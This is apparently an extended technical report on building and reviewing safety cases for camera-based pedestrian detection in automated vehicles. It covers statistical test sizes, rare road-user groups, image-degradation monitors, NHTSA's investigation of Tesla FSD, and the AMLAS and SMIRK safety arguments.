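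AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) filled that gap by testing fluorescent work clothes with four newer cars, each of which made five runs per condition. At night, the cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes and in 13 of 20 when it wore work clothes. The work clothes therefore made little difference on average. But the Honda Accord avoided the mannequin in two of five runs with ordinary clothes, and did not brake in any of the five with work clothes. By day, the same car avoided the mannequin in all five runs with each outfit.

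This result comes from only five runs with one mannequin in one set of work clothes, but it is the clearest sign in any of these studies that darkness can create a difference between groups that does not exist by day. A developer would have missed it by testing work clothes only in daylight and using only ordinary clothes for the tests in darkness. The list of groups for a segmenter should therefore include people in reflective clothing, and the tests have to include night images of them.

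### How many different people a test needs

Suppose the segmenter recognises every wheelchair user in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the n cases are independent, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a limit of 1%, the developer needs about 300 wheelchair users and no misses.

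If the segmenter misses x people, the bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, for k from 0 to x

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound. It uses the binomial formula directly, whereas the common approximation, p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails for small numbers. With no misses, the approximation gives a margin of error of zero, however few people were in the test.

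| Misses in the test | People needed for a 4.5% limit | People needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 299 |
| 1 | 104 | 473 |
| 2 | 138 | 628 |
| 3 | 170 | 773 |

The developer has to choose a row before the test. A developer who starts with 299 people and adds more after each miss until the results fit a row gets extra chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A segmenter also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of recognising all 299 people.

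**Counting people instead of frames.** The formula needs independent cases, and frames of the same person are not independent. If m frames of one person have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 55 frames of an approach are worth about two. In one of Liu and colleagues' test videos, cane users appear 7,770 times, but the labels list only three identities. If a detector found all 7,770, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.04% for appearances and 63% for people.

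Even the number of people can overstate how many cases a test covers. If 300 volunteers take turns in three wheelchairs, and the segmenter's errors depend on the wheelchair's appearance, the test covers only three cases. Volunteers should therefore bring their own wheelchairs.

To check the per-frame limit of 4.5%, the developer can test one random frame from each person. To check the main requirement, the developer has to test whole approaches, each to a different person, and count those with 14 or more misses. The requirement allows 1 such dangerous approach in 10 million, so a direct test would take about 30 million people in every group. A test of a thousand wheelchair users with no dangerous approaches supports a limit of 0.3%, which is 30,000 times too high. Tests of this size can rule out common failures in a group, but for rarer failures the safety case needs something else, such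 as a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

A test that covers five groups (children, wheelchair users, people with prams, riders of unusual vehicles and people lying down), four degradations (noise, defocus, motion blur and compression) and three severities has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. At 300 people per combination, the developer needs 18,000 people.

That number is based on filming new people for every cell, which is unnecessary. The developer can film 300 people from each group in sharp images and add all twelve combinations of degradation and severity afterwards. This takes 1,500 people, and the bound for each cell remains valid. However, it relies more heavily on the assumption that artificial degradation resembles real degradation. Filming the same volunteers again at night reduces this reliance.

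The safety case can still claim with at least 95% confidence that all 60 cells meet the limit if the developer makes the claim only when every cell passes, because a bad cell would have to pass its own test. If the developer instead keeps the cells that pass and excludes the others from the ODD, one in 20 cells with a miss rate right at the limit would pass by luck and stay in the ODD.

### Filling the empty cells

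Most projects will have cells with few people or none. There are several ways to fill them, and each needs its own argument.

The developer can collect images of wheelchair users by filming volunteers on a closed road with the car's own camera, or by searching the fleet's recordings. Filming volunteers provides the strongest available evidence, although people who know that a camera is coming may behave differently from people in traffic. If engineers search the recordings with the segmenter itself, they find mostly the wheelchair users it recognises, and the measured miss rate is too low. They need a different search method, such as using lidar or having people watch the recordings.

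Developers cannot ask volunteers to lie down in front of a moving car. For some of these scenes they can use a mannequin or a parked car instead, but if they use a mannequin, they have to show that the segmenter responds to it as it does to a person. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to tune their systems to the mannequin.

**Simulation.** In a simulator, the developer can replace an adult with a child and keep the rest of the scene the same, which helps in finding failures and studying their causes. But simulated images can differ from real ones in ways that affect the segmenter, and Liu and colleagues note that they often lack the variety of real surroundings. Where a cell has plenty of real data, the developer can check the simulator by comparing its miss rates for adults with real ones. If they agree, that is evidence that the light and streets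 are simulated well enough, but it doesn't validate the simulated wheelchairs.

The number of images in a synthetic dataset can also be misleading, because a simulator contains only what somebody has decided to model. The dataset that Brüggemann and colleagues used has 118,082 frames but no cyclists.

**Inserted and generated people.** Engineers can cut a wheelchair user out of one photograph and paste them into others, or have an image generator add one. Pasted figures often have hard edges, the wrong light and no shadow, which may make them easier or harder to recognise than real people. Li and colleagues decided against generated images for this reason. The developer should insert the person before adding noise, blur or compression, so that the degradation affects the figure and the background alike. Pasting one wheelchair user into 300 street scenes tests how the background affects recognition,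 but not how recognition varies between wheelchair users. Generated figures may not be much more varied if the generator's training images contained few wheelchairs.

The developer can also estimate the miss rate for an empty cell from neighbouring cells. A common assumption is that a degradation multiplies the odds of a miss (misses divided by hits) by the same factor for every group. Li and colleagues' results for one detector, YOLOX, can be used to check this. YOLOX missed 10.8% of adults by day and 17.8% at night, so darkness multiplied the odds by 1.79. It missed 40.8% of children by day, which gives odds of 0.69. Multiplying these by 1.79 gives odds of 1.23, or a predicted miss rate of 55.2% at night, close to the measured rate of 54.9%.

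Over all eight detectors, the predictions are wrong by 3 points on average and by 8 at most, no more than expected with 71 children. Pooling would therefore have worked quite well here, but it would have failed for the Honda Accord. Work clothes made no difference by day, so the method predicts none at night, but the car stopped responding altogether when they were worn at night. Pooling assumes that no such combination exists, and nobody has tested that assumption for an empty cell.

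Herd and colleagues take more care by estimating each cell separately, starting from a stated prior belief. Their detector found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The estimated detection rate there ranges from 22% to 28%, but this range reflects only the choice of prior. The exact two-sided 95% interval is 8% to 45%.

A prior greatly reduces the number of people needed in the test only if it already favours low miss rates. With a uniform prior, which treats every miss rate as equally likely, the developer needs 298 people without a miss to support the 1% limit, one fewer than without a prior. A more favourable prior reduces the number further, but the developer then needs evidence for that prior.

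Herd and colleagues also simulated what happens when easy cases end up in a difficult cell. A few sorting errors can greatly change the detection rate in a small cell. In their data, the detector found 65% of 4,242 people in clear daylight. If the image-sorting software put 1% of them, 42 people, in the foggy cell by mistake, the detection rate there would rise from 23% to about 50%. Someone should therefore check every image in the small cells by hand.

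### Training for rare road users and its cost

If a group fails the test, the developer can try to make the segmenter favour it, starting with the rule that turns probabilities into labels. The segmenter can divide each class's probability by that class's share of pixels in the training data and pick the class with the largest result, instead of the most probable class.

Suppose people make up 1% of the pixels and road 35%, and a pixel has a 4% probability of being person and a 96% probability of being road. The normal rule labels it road. The alternative divides each probability by the class's share of pixels, giving 0.04/0.01 = 4 for person and 0.96/0.35 = 2.7 for road, and labels it person. Between these two classes, the alternative chooses person whenever its probability exceeds 2.8%, which is equivalent to treating a miss as 35 times as harmful as a false alarm.

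If the probabilities are accurate, about 97 of 100 pixels near that threshold are road. Some of these road pixels will form patches that the planner treats as a person. If the planner brakes after three false detections in a row, as in the earlier example, and the detections are independent, doubling the rate of false detections makes needless braking eight times as frequent.

The rule also applies the same threshold to the whole class, so it helps a wheelchair user whose pixels have a person probability of 4% but not one whose pixels have 1%. Lowering the threshold further to include the latter user would add still more false alarms elsewhere.

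Developers can instead change the training by repeating images of rare groups or giving more weight to errors on them. Giving more weight to all person pixels has much the same effect as the alternative rule, including the false alarms. To favour wheelchair users, developers need labels that identify them. With only a few dozen examples, the network may memorise those people.

General methods for handling imbalanced training data don't necessarily improve recognition of rare and vulnerable road users. RetinaNet, one of eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, gives more weight to difficult examples in training so that the many easy background examples do not dominate. It still missed 44% of children and 14% of adults, the widest gap among the eight detectors.

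Another approach is to make the segmenter rely less on features that vary from person to person, such as clothing colour. In *Just Drive*, Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) found that changing the colours of street images lowered the mIoU of segmenters by up to 85.5%. They added a second output that predicts the colours from the network's internal features, and trained the rest of the network to make this prediction impossible. The retrained segmenter performed better on images with changed colours and was consistently better on the "human" class. That class again combines everyone, so it is unclear whether the result extends to a road worker in orange or a child in a costume.

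All these methods need images of the same few people as the test. Nobody who appears in the training images may appear in the test, or the test will partly measure what the model has memorised. A developer who has filmed 350 wheelchair users and needs 299 for the test has 51 left for training. The real people should go into the test, because simulated and inserted people are more useful for training, where an unrealistic example reduces accuracy somewhat and the test can reveal the loss.

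## Detecting degraded images while driving

Testing the segmenter can't prevent the camera from sometimes delivering images that are worse than the agreed severity limit. Goal G3 in the background section's example argument is that the car detects blur beyond this limit and slows down in time. A degradation monitor does the detection by judging, during driving, whether the image is good enough to rely on. If it isn't, the car slows, stops or hands control to a person.

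### How much risk a monitor leaves

No monitor catches every bad image. For one kind of degradation, the remaining risk is a product of three probabilities:

remaining risk = P(image is degraded) × P(monitor misses this) × P(segmenter then fails)

The segmenter fails if the dangerous pattern of 14 or more misses occurs. A warning that comes too late counts as a miss by the monitor.

In the running example, blur that raises the per-frame miss rate to 30% in 1% of approaches increases the risk to about 80,000 times the budget. The monitor may therefore fail to detect the blur in at most 1 in 80,000 of these approaches. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need to test the monitor on 240,000 blurred approaches with no failures to show this.

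Suppose the developer first improves the segmenter so that the same blur raises its miss rate only to 10%. The pattern then occurs in 1 of 1,200 blurred approaches. The monitor can miss up to 1.2% of blurred approaches, and about 250 of them without a monitor miss are enough evidence. A monitor therefore helps a mediocre segmenter far more than a nearly useless one. Both calculations overstate the monitor's allowable miss rate, because they assign the whole budget to blur.

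The third factor is easy to get wrong because it is the failure rate in degraded images that the monitor has wrongly passed, which can differ from the rate in all degraded images. Suppose that in 10,000 blurred approaches, the monitor misses the blur in 100 and the failure pattern occurs in 1,000. If the two events are independent, they will occur together in about 10 approaches. If the monitor misses only mild blur, which the segmenter handles well, they may never occur together. But if the failure pattern occurs in all 100 approaches where the monitor misses the blur, the risk is ten times what independence suggests.

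The monitor may fail on the same images as the segmenter, because both use the same camera image and often the same engineers trained them on similar data. If neither was trained on images of low sun on a wet road, both may fail there. A small smear on the windshield can also hide a child while leaving almost all of the image sharp, so the monitor may not warn. The developer should run both components on the same recordings and count the approaches in which the segmenter fails without a timely warning from the monitor.

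The developer has to set the monitor's threshold for the group that the segmenter first misses too often as images degrade, even if that group is rare. If the miss rate reaches 4.5% at a blur of 6 pixels for adults but at 3 pixels for children, a monitor that warns at 6 pixels warns too late to protect children.

### Three signals compared

A monitor can use a general image-quality score, the perception network's confidence, or a network trained to recognise degradation. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* compared all three on KITTI images with artificial degradation. It increased each of twelve degradations from severity 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran YOLOv8, a common object detector, on the resulting images. It counted the detector as having failed once average precision dropped by 20%. The lead time is the gap in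 severity between the monitor's warning and that failure.

| Signal | Type | Correlation with the detector's precision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | Image quality | 0.59 | None |
| NIQE | Image quality | 0.73 | None |
| PIQE | Image quality | 0.72 | None |
| Detector's average confidence | Confidence | 0.90 | None |
| Distance from clean images | Anomaly detection | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Camera health index | Trained monitor | 0.95 | 0.47 |

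The fifth signal partly resembles the trained monitor. It uses a network that had already learned general image features to measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean KITTI images. It was not trained on degradations.

The "None" in the table applies only to the threshold used in the test. A signal that worsens steadily with severity will warn earlier if the developer moves its threshold, but it will also give more false warnings. A fair comparison would therefore set the thresholds so that every signal has the same rate of false warnings. The 0.95 is doubtful. It is supposed to cover the seven degradations under which the detector failed, but the paper's separate correlations for those seven average 0.83, which is below the figure for confidence.

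**Image quality scores.** BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE estimate quality from the statistics of a single image, without a clean version for comparison. They need no labelled driving data and would detect a lens badly out of focus. But they produce one number for the whole image. In the running example, a child 35 metres away covers about 0.05% of the image, so a smear over the child barely changes the score. The score can also be poor for an image in which the segmenter still finds everyone.

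The segmenter converts its class scores for each pixel into probabilities, and its **confidence** is the probability of the most likely class. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 90% of pixels labelled with 90% confidence have the right label. Developers often correct confidence after training by temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a number T before the conversion. They choose T using labelled images that the segmenter did not train on. A T above 1 makes the segmenter less confident.

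For example, suppose a pixel's probabilities are 98% for road and 2% for person. With T = 2, these become 87.5% and 12.5%. Road is still the more probable class, but the earlier rule labels a pixel "person" when that probability exceeds 10%, so the car now treats the pixel as an obstacle. Calibration can therefore affect whether the car brakes, even though temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable.

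Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied two faults in more flexible corrections. The first is that adding a constant to all of a pixel's class scores leaves its probabilities unchanged but can change the corrected ones. For example, if a correction halves the road score and leaves the person score alone, scores of 4 for road and 2 for person give an 88% probability of road before correction and 50% after. Scores of 14 and 12 also give 88% before correction, but less than 1% after. In a segmenter this constant varies across the image, so two pixels with the same original probabilities can have different corrected confidence.

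The second fault is that a flexible correction can change the winning label and make the segmentation worse. Kirscher and colleagues built versions of the corrections without these faults and tested them on ordinary photographs, medical images and artificially corrupted images. Removing the dependence on the constant improved calibration in most comparisons. Versions that keep the winning label can't damage the segmentation, and they still calibrated well.

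These corrections are sensible, and a developer who uses confidence should adopt them, but they don't establish that confidence is a good enough alarm. Kirscher and colleagues compared corrections with one another, and the better of two can still leave the network overconfident in heavy blur. Calibration is also an average over many pixels. Kirscher and colleagues note that miscalibration is especially common near the edges of objects, and when a distant child is only a few pixels wide, most of those pixels are near an edge. If the segmenter labels that child as road with 98% confidence, its confidence gives no warning.

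### The camera health index

The index in the last row of the table combines the severities of the twelve degradations, which are fog, rain, snow, low light, motion blur, defocus, glare, vignetting (dark corners), sensor noise, exposure shift, JPEG compression and an obstructed lens. A network estimates each severity sᵢ from a single image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a formula combines the estimates:

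H = (1 − s₁)^e₁ × (1 − s₂)^e₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^e₁₂

H is 1 for a perfect image. The exponents e represent how dangerous each degradation is, ranging from 0.76 for JPEG compression to 1.84 for an obstructed lens. H counts as "healthy" at 0.9 or above, "degraded" from 0.6 up to 0.9, and "critical" below 0.6.

Motion blur has an exponent of 1.54. At severity 0.3, with nothing else wrong:

H = (1 − 0.3)^1.54 = 0.58, which is critical

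The same severity of JPEG compression gives:

H = (1 − 0.3)^0.76 = 0.76, which is degraded

If both occur together, H is 0.58 × 0.76 = 0.44. Because H is a product, one severe fault is enough to bring it close to zero. An average over twelve degradations would stay high if the other eleven values were good.

The paper proposes a response for each range. In a degraded state, the car could keep a greater distance from the vehicle ahead or check the camera against other sensors. In a critical state, it could alert the driver, hand over control, or perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road. The thresholds are not safety limits, and the paper leaves it to developers to recalibrate them for their own vehicle.

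On test images, the monitor's estimate of H was off by 0.064 on average. The correct value came from applying the same formula to the severities that the software had added, so the small error shows that the network can reproduce the formula, but not whether the formula tracks danger. For example, although motion blur and defocus have the same exponent, the detector failed under motion blur but not under defocus at any severity.

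The lead time of 0.47 is an average over the seven degradations under which the detector failed:

| Degradation | Lead time in severity units |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.9 |
| Snow | 0.7 |
| Fog | 0.5 |
| Obstructed lens | 0.5 |
| Rain | 0.3 |
| Low light | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 0.1 |

For motion blur, the warning came only one test step before the detector failed. The warning threshold was an H of 0.8. If the monitor follows its formula, it warns at the 0.2 step and H becomes critical at 0.3, the step at which the detector fails, so a car that waits for "critical" before braking would react too late.

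The result for compression looks best, but the monitor may simply warn too easily. The severity scale ends at 1, so a lead time of 0.9 means that the monitor warned at severity 0.1 or lower, where the formula still gives a healthy value of at least 0.92. A monitor that warns about nearly clean images easily achieves long lead times, and the paper's tables don't include how often this one warns about perfectly clean images.

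The definition of failure is also too lax for the running example. Suppose a network finds 96% of pedestrians in sharp images and 20% fewer in degraded ones. It then misses 23% of pedestrians in the degraded images, and at that rate the dangerous pattern occurs in about 40% of approaches. The network reaches the 4.5% limit at a much lower severity, when the monitor may not have warned yet. A developer would have to repeat the test with the car's own segmenter and count missed people.

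Training on artificial degradation leaves further gaps. The software never combined more than two degradations in one image, and it never paired extreme glare with severe low light, although oncoming headlights on an unlit road produce both. The twelve degradations also do not include dust. On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor recognised the type of weather with a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is encouraging because it was trained only on artificial weather. However, nobody knows the correct H for those photographs.

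Besides H, the network produces a map of the unreliable parts of the image, and the paper suggests averaging this map inside each detected object's box. The average can indicate that a detection may be unreliable, but it can't reveal a missed pedestrian, because there is no box to average over. For a segmenter, it makes more sense to check the map over the area the vehicle is about to enter according to the planner.

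A monitor of this kind can also overlook blur that affects only the road user. The crossing cyclist in the earlier calculation is smeared over 10 pixels while the parked cars and buildings stay sharp. The car can handle this case without analyzing the image, by reading the exposure time from the camera and treating every exposure above a set length as degraded.

### Noticing in time

When lead time is measured in units of severity, the number of seconds it gives the car depends on how fast the image degrades. If fog thickens evenly from severity 0 to 1 over two minutes, a lead time of 0.47 gives the car 56 seconds. If the car turns a corner into low sun and the image goes from 0 to 1 in half a second, the same lead time gives it about a quarter of a second, or two to three frames.

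How much warning the car needs depends on its speed and how it responds. Suppose the car in the running example is travelling at 40 km/h and glare sets in just as a pedestrian comes into view 35 metres ahead. Emergency braking takes almost 22 metres, so the car has to start braking within 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames. In that time the monitor has to detect the glare and the planner has to start braking, even though the pedestrian has not been detected.

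Handing over to a person is slower. If the driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake, the car travels 33 metres in that time and hits the pedestrian almost without slowing. Three seconds is an assumption, and a project would have to measure the actual time with drivers who aren't expecting the alert, but an inattentive driver could not plausibly respond within 1.2 seconds. The car therefore has to start braking by itself, whether or not it also alerts someone.

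The car also needs time to slow down. If the segmenter recognises pedestrians reliably only within 15 metres in the degraded image, and the car needs half a second to react, the highest safe speed is about 28 km/h. Comfortable braking from 40 to 28 km/h takes 1.7 seconds and 16 metres. The monitor therefore has to warn while the segmenter still recognises pedestrians reliably at considerably more than 15 metres.

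An oversensitive monitor gives early warnings but also slows the car unnecessarily. At ten images per second, a false-warning rate of 0.1% means 36 false warnings an hour. If the car reacts only after five flagged images in a row, it ignores most isolated errors, but it also reacts 0.4 seconds later and travels 4.4 metres in that time. The crash budget for needless braking also applies to these false warnings.

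### The investigation of Tesla's degradation monitor

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a monitor for degraded images that is already in use on the road, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and a person must watch the road the whole time and step in when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla introduced the monitor when it began to stop using radar in mid-2021.

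NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian (Krisher, 2024, *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*). It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on March 18, 2026. NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes and one death. It gives the conditions as glare and "airborne obscurants", such as dust. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash.

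The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the opening summary of the second stage, NHTSA extended its concern to the updated monitor, put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million, and listed six more incidents to examine.

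Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each, the monitor gave no warning or a late one, and FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes confirm that the monitor and FSD's vehicle detection can fail together. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators look at crashes, and a crash is unlikely unless both fail. Nine crashes are also a poor basis for estimating a rate, because NHTSA doesn't know how many drives through glare ended safely and believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

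The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, stands by the camera-only design. In April 2025 Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this means using the sensor's raw counts, it could recover detail that the image processor discards. But it can't help where the light has saturated the sensor, because every saturated pixel records the same maximum, whatever is behind the glare.

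NHTSA has asked Tesla to substantiate such statements. In a letter of July 2, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency quotes Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether it is accurate. The letter also asks how long the system takes between these events:

- an obstruction to vision comes into view, and the system recognises it
- the system recognises it, and decides to continue or disengage
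- the system first detects poor visibility, and alerts the driver
- the system issues the alert, and disengages

Any safety case that relies on a monitor needs the same intervals. They add up to the time between the first obstruction and the first braking. Multiplying that time by the car's speed gives the distance the car travels before it starts to brake.

NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct warnings, false warnings and misses for two versions of the monitor, the number of their training images that show fog, glare or dust, and the trade-offs Tesla made to reduce false braking. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers notice a silent yellow message later than a red one with a chime, the update lengthened the response time even though it did not change the monitor.

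The letter's definitions are useful to other developers. A crash counts if FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a last-moment handover doesn't remove the crash from the statistics. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle can't clear, and notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness. But a safety case for a segmenter must still cover darkness, because noise and long exposures remain even with the headlights on.

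Tesla's answers to 24 requests were due on August 12, but on August 6, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the one about the time between the last visibility alert and each crash. The request for the four intervals kept its August deadline. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

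Nedelea reported in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 of Tesla's FSD began to reach early-access users in November, with a claimed 25-fold drop in critical interventions by drivers. Tesla did not disclose the baseline. Even with a baseline, the number of interventions would be weak evidence about the monitor, because a driver who gets no warning may not intervene.

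## Assembling and reviewing the safety case

The developer now has a limit on misses, a list of degradations, test results for each group of people and a degradation monitor. The safety case combines these into one argument that someone else can check.

### One branch, from claim to evidence

This branch covers blur in the running example, and its results are invented. The 3-pixel boundary is the blur at which the segmenter in the earlier example began to miss too many children.

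- **Goal G1:** Blur makes the segmenter miss a pedestrian in the lane 14 or more times in 55 frames in at most 1 of 10 million approaches. This holds for each listed group.
  - **Context C1:** City streets at 40 km/h, by day and by night. The groups are adults, children, wheelchair users, people with prams and road workers.
  - **Assumption A1:** The tracker is already following the pedestrian when the car is 35 metres away.
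  - **Strategy S1:** Argue separately about blur of 1 to 3 pixels and stronger blur, then add the risks.
    - **Goal G2:** Blur of 1 to 3 pixels occurs in at most 5% of approaches to pedestrians, and stronger blur in at most 0.1%.
      - **Assumption A2:** The recorded streets and seasons match those in which the car will drive.
      - **Solution Sn1:** Blur measurements from the fleet's recordings of such approaches.
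    - **Goal G3:** In blur of 1 to 3 pixels, the pattern occurs in at most 0.3% of approaches to each group.
      - **Assumption A3:** The people in the test vary as much as the people on the road.
      - **Solution Sn2:** Test of 1,000 people per group, one approach each, without a single dangerous approach.
      - **Solution Sn3:** Data report showing that nobody in the test appears in the training images.
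    - **Goal G4:** The blur added to the test images affects the segmenter as the camera's own blur does.
      - **Assumption A4:** The segmenter responds to mannequins as it does to people.
      - **Solution Sn4:** Photographs of mannequins, some blurred by the camera and some by software.
    - **Goal G5:** In stronger blur, the car fails to slow down in time in at most 0.1% of approaches.
      - **Assumption A5:** Once the car has slowed, it can stop for anyone in the lane.
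      - **Solution Sn5:** Test of the monitor and brakes in 3,000 approaches with strong blur, all of them successful.

All the lower goals in this branch can be true while G1 is false, even though the branch looks complete. Blur of 1 to 3 pixels contributes up to 0.05 × 0.003 = 0.00015, and stronger blur contributes up to 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total could reach about 1 in 6,600 approaches, some 1,500 times the limit.

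These are upper bounds, so the real risk may be far lower, but the evidence doesn't show that it is. The developer can't solve this by recruiting more volunteers, because testing the weaker blur alone would require 1.5 million people per group. The remaining options are to slow the vehicle in milder blur too, add evidence from another sensor, or make a weaker safety claim.

### AMLAS and BSI's worked example

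AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such arguments. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a GSN pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence.

| Stage | What the developer has to show | In the branch above |
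|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the car's safety requirements the network has to meet, and where | C1 |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness that follow from them | G1 and the 3-pixel boundary |
| 3. Data | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Sn3, A3 |
| 4. Learning | Reasons for the choice of network and training | Missing |
| 5. Verification | Tests on unseen data, independent of the developers | Sn2, Sn4 |
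| 6. Deployment | The network still works in the car, and the car detects when assumptions fail | Sn5, in part |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs. It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. They translate these requirements into one score, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. The detector must maintain this score in rain, fog, glare and unusual light, and when signs are obscured or damaged.

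BSI, the British standards body, published much the same example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) adds a filter that can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and can then put the car into a safe state. The filter is a simple degradation monitor, but Hawkins gives no thresholds or tests for it. Hawkins also omits blur, noise and compression from the conditions in which the detector has to keep its score.

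The average precision score is a weak part of the argument because a detector can pass without meeting the original requirement of 95%. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms, and never finds the other 10%, has an average precision of 0.90 and passes. Both documents tell the developer to justify the threshold, but neither contains a calculation that does so.

The data requirement is also hard to meet because it calls for images of every viable combination of conditions, and the table of conditions allows up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 of them. Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, an average of less than one image for each class under each combination. In the example, signs warning of particular animals were too rare, so they were merged into one class to balance the data. If a developer merged wheelchair users with other pedestrians in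 the same way, the report would no longer show that the data had too few images of wheelchair users.

In the example, the chosen network keeps its mAP of 0.9 in artificial fog up to a haze level of 0.5. The developer still has to convert that level to visibility in metres. The stated aim is to do no worse than a competent human driver, but neither document reports how drivers performed on the same images.

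Hawkins says the example does not address every requirement of ISO/PAS 8800 and shows only one round of a process that developers would repeat. Paterson and colleagues list as open questions how to define precise metrics, how to justify the data criteria in terms of safety, and how to keep the evidence valid over the system's life.

### SMIRK, an open safety case for pedestrian braking

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and published the code, the images and the whole safety case. Radar finds an object on a collision course, and a camera-based detector classifies it as a pedestrian or not. An anomaly detector then rejects anything that looks unlike the training images, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

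The ODD is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The requirements cover only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road. The simulator's catalogue contained eight figures, none in a wheelchair.

SMIRK thus handles image degradation by excluding it from the ODD, which is legitimate if the system can detect when the car has left the ODD. Borg and colleagues first ran the anomaly detector on whole images, where it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but couldn't pick out small objects. They therefore limited it to the area around each detection, so the finished system has no check on the image as a whole.

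An independent team tested the network on about 209,000 images:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

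Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements. Their own figures cast doubt on this in two places.

The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, while the results table uses 3%. The system's rate of 2.3% is within the table's limit but exceeds the one in the requirement.

The other problem is that all those images show only three pedestrians: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Across all distances, the anomaly detector added 13 misses for the woman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the worker. Borg and colleagues don't give the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, but their counts imply about 8.4%, which is above the 7% limit even though the average is 3.2%. The only group they checked separately was children, whom they considered the hardest case, and that group passed.

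The anomaly detector had been trained on figures in casual and business clothes, so it probably did not recognize the worker as a pedestrian. In SMIRK, a rejected object stays rejected whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection lasts for the rest of the approach. This is especially serious for a car that relies on later images to detect a person it missed earlier.

Tests of the complete system did not reveal this. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the pedestrian was only 15 and 20 metres away at the start.

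Some of Borg and colleagues' lessons are also useful for real cars. A simulator contains only what somebody has put there, so the network learns little about what is not a pedestrian. Their team also needed time to agree on what a false positive was, because a box that fits a real pedestrian badly counts as one, even though a car is right to brake for it.

### Trying to defeat the argument

The worker's miss rate is an example of a defeater, a reason to think that a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. Reviewers can look for defeaters systematically. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, mark six places where an argument about pedestrian recognition needs extra support:

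- the assumptions about the ODD and the connected components
- the step from the car's safety requirements to the network's limits
- the training process
- the training data
- the test data
- the step from test results to performance on the road

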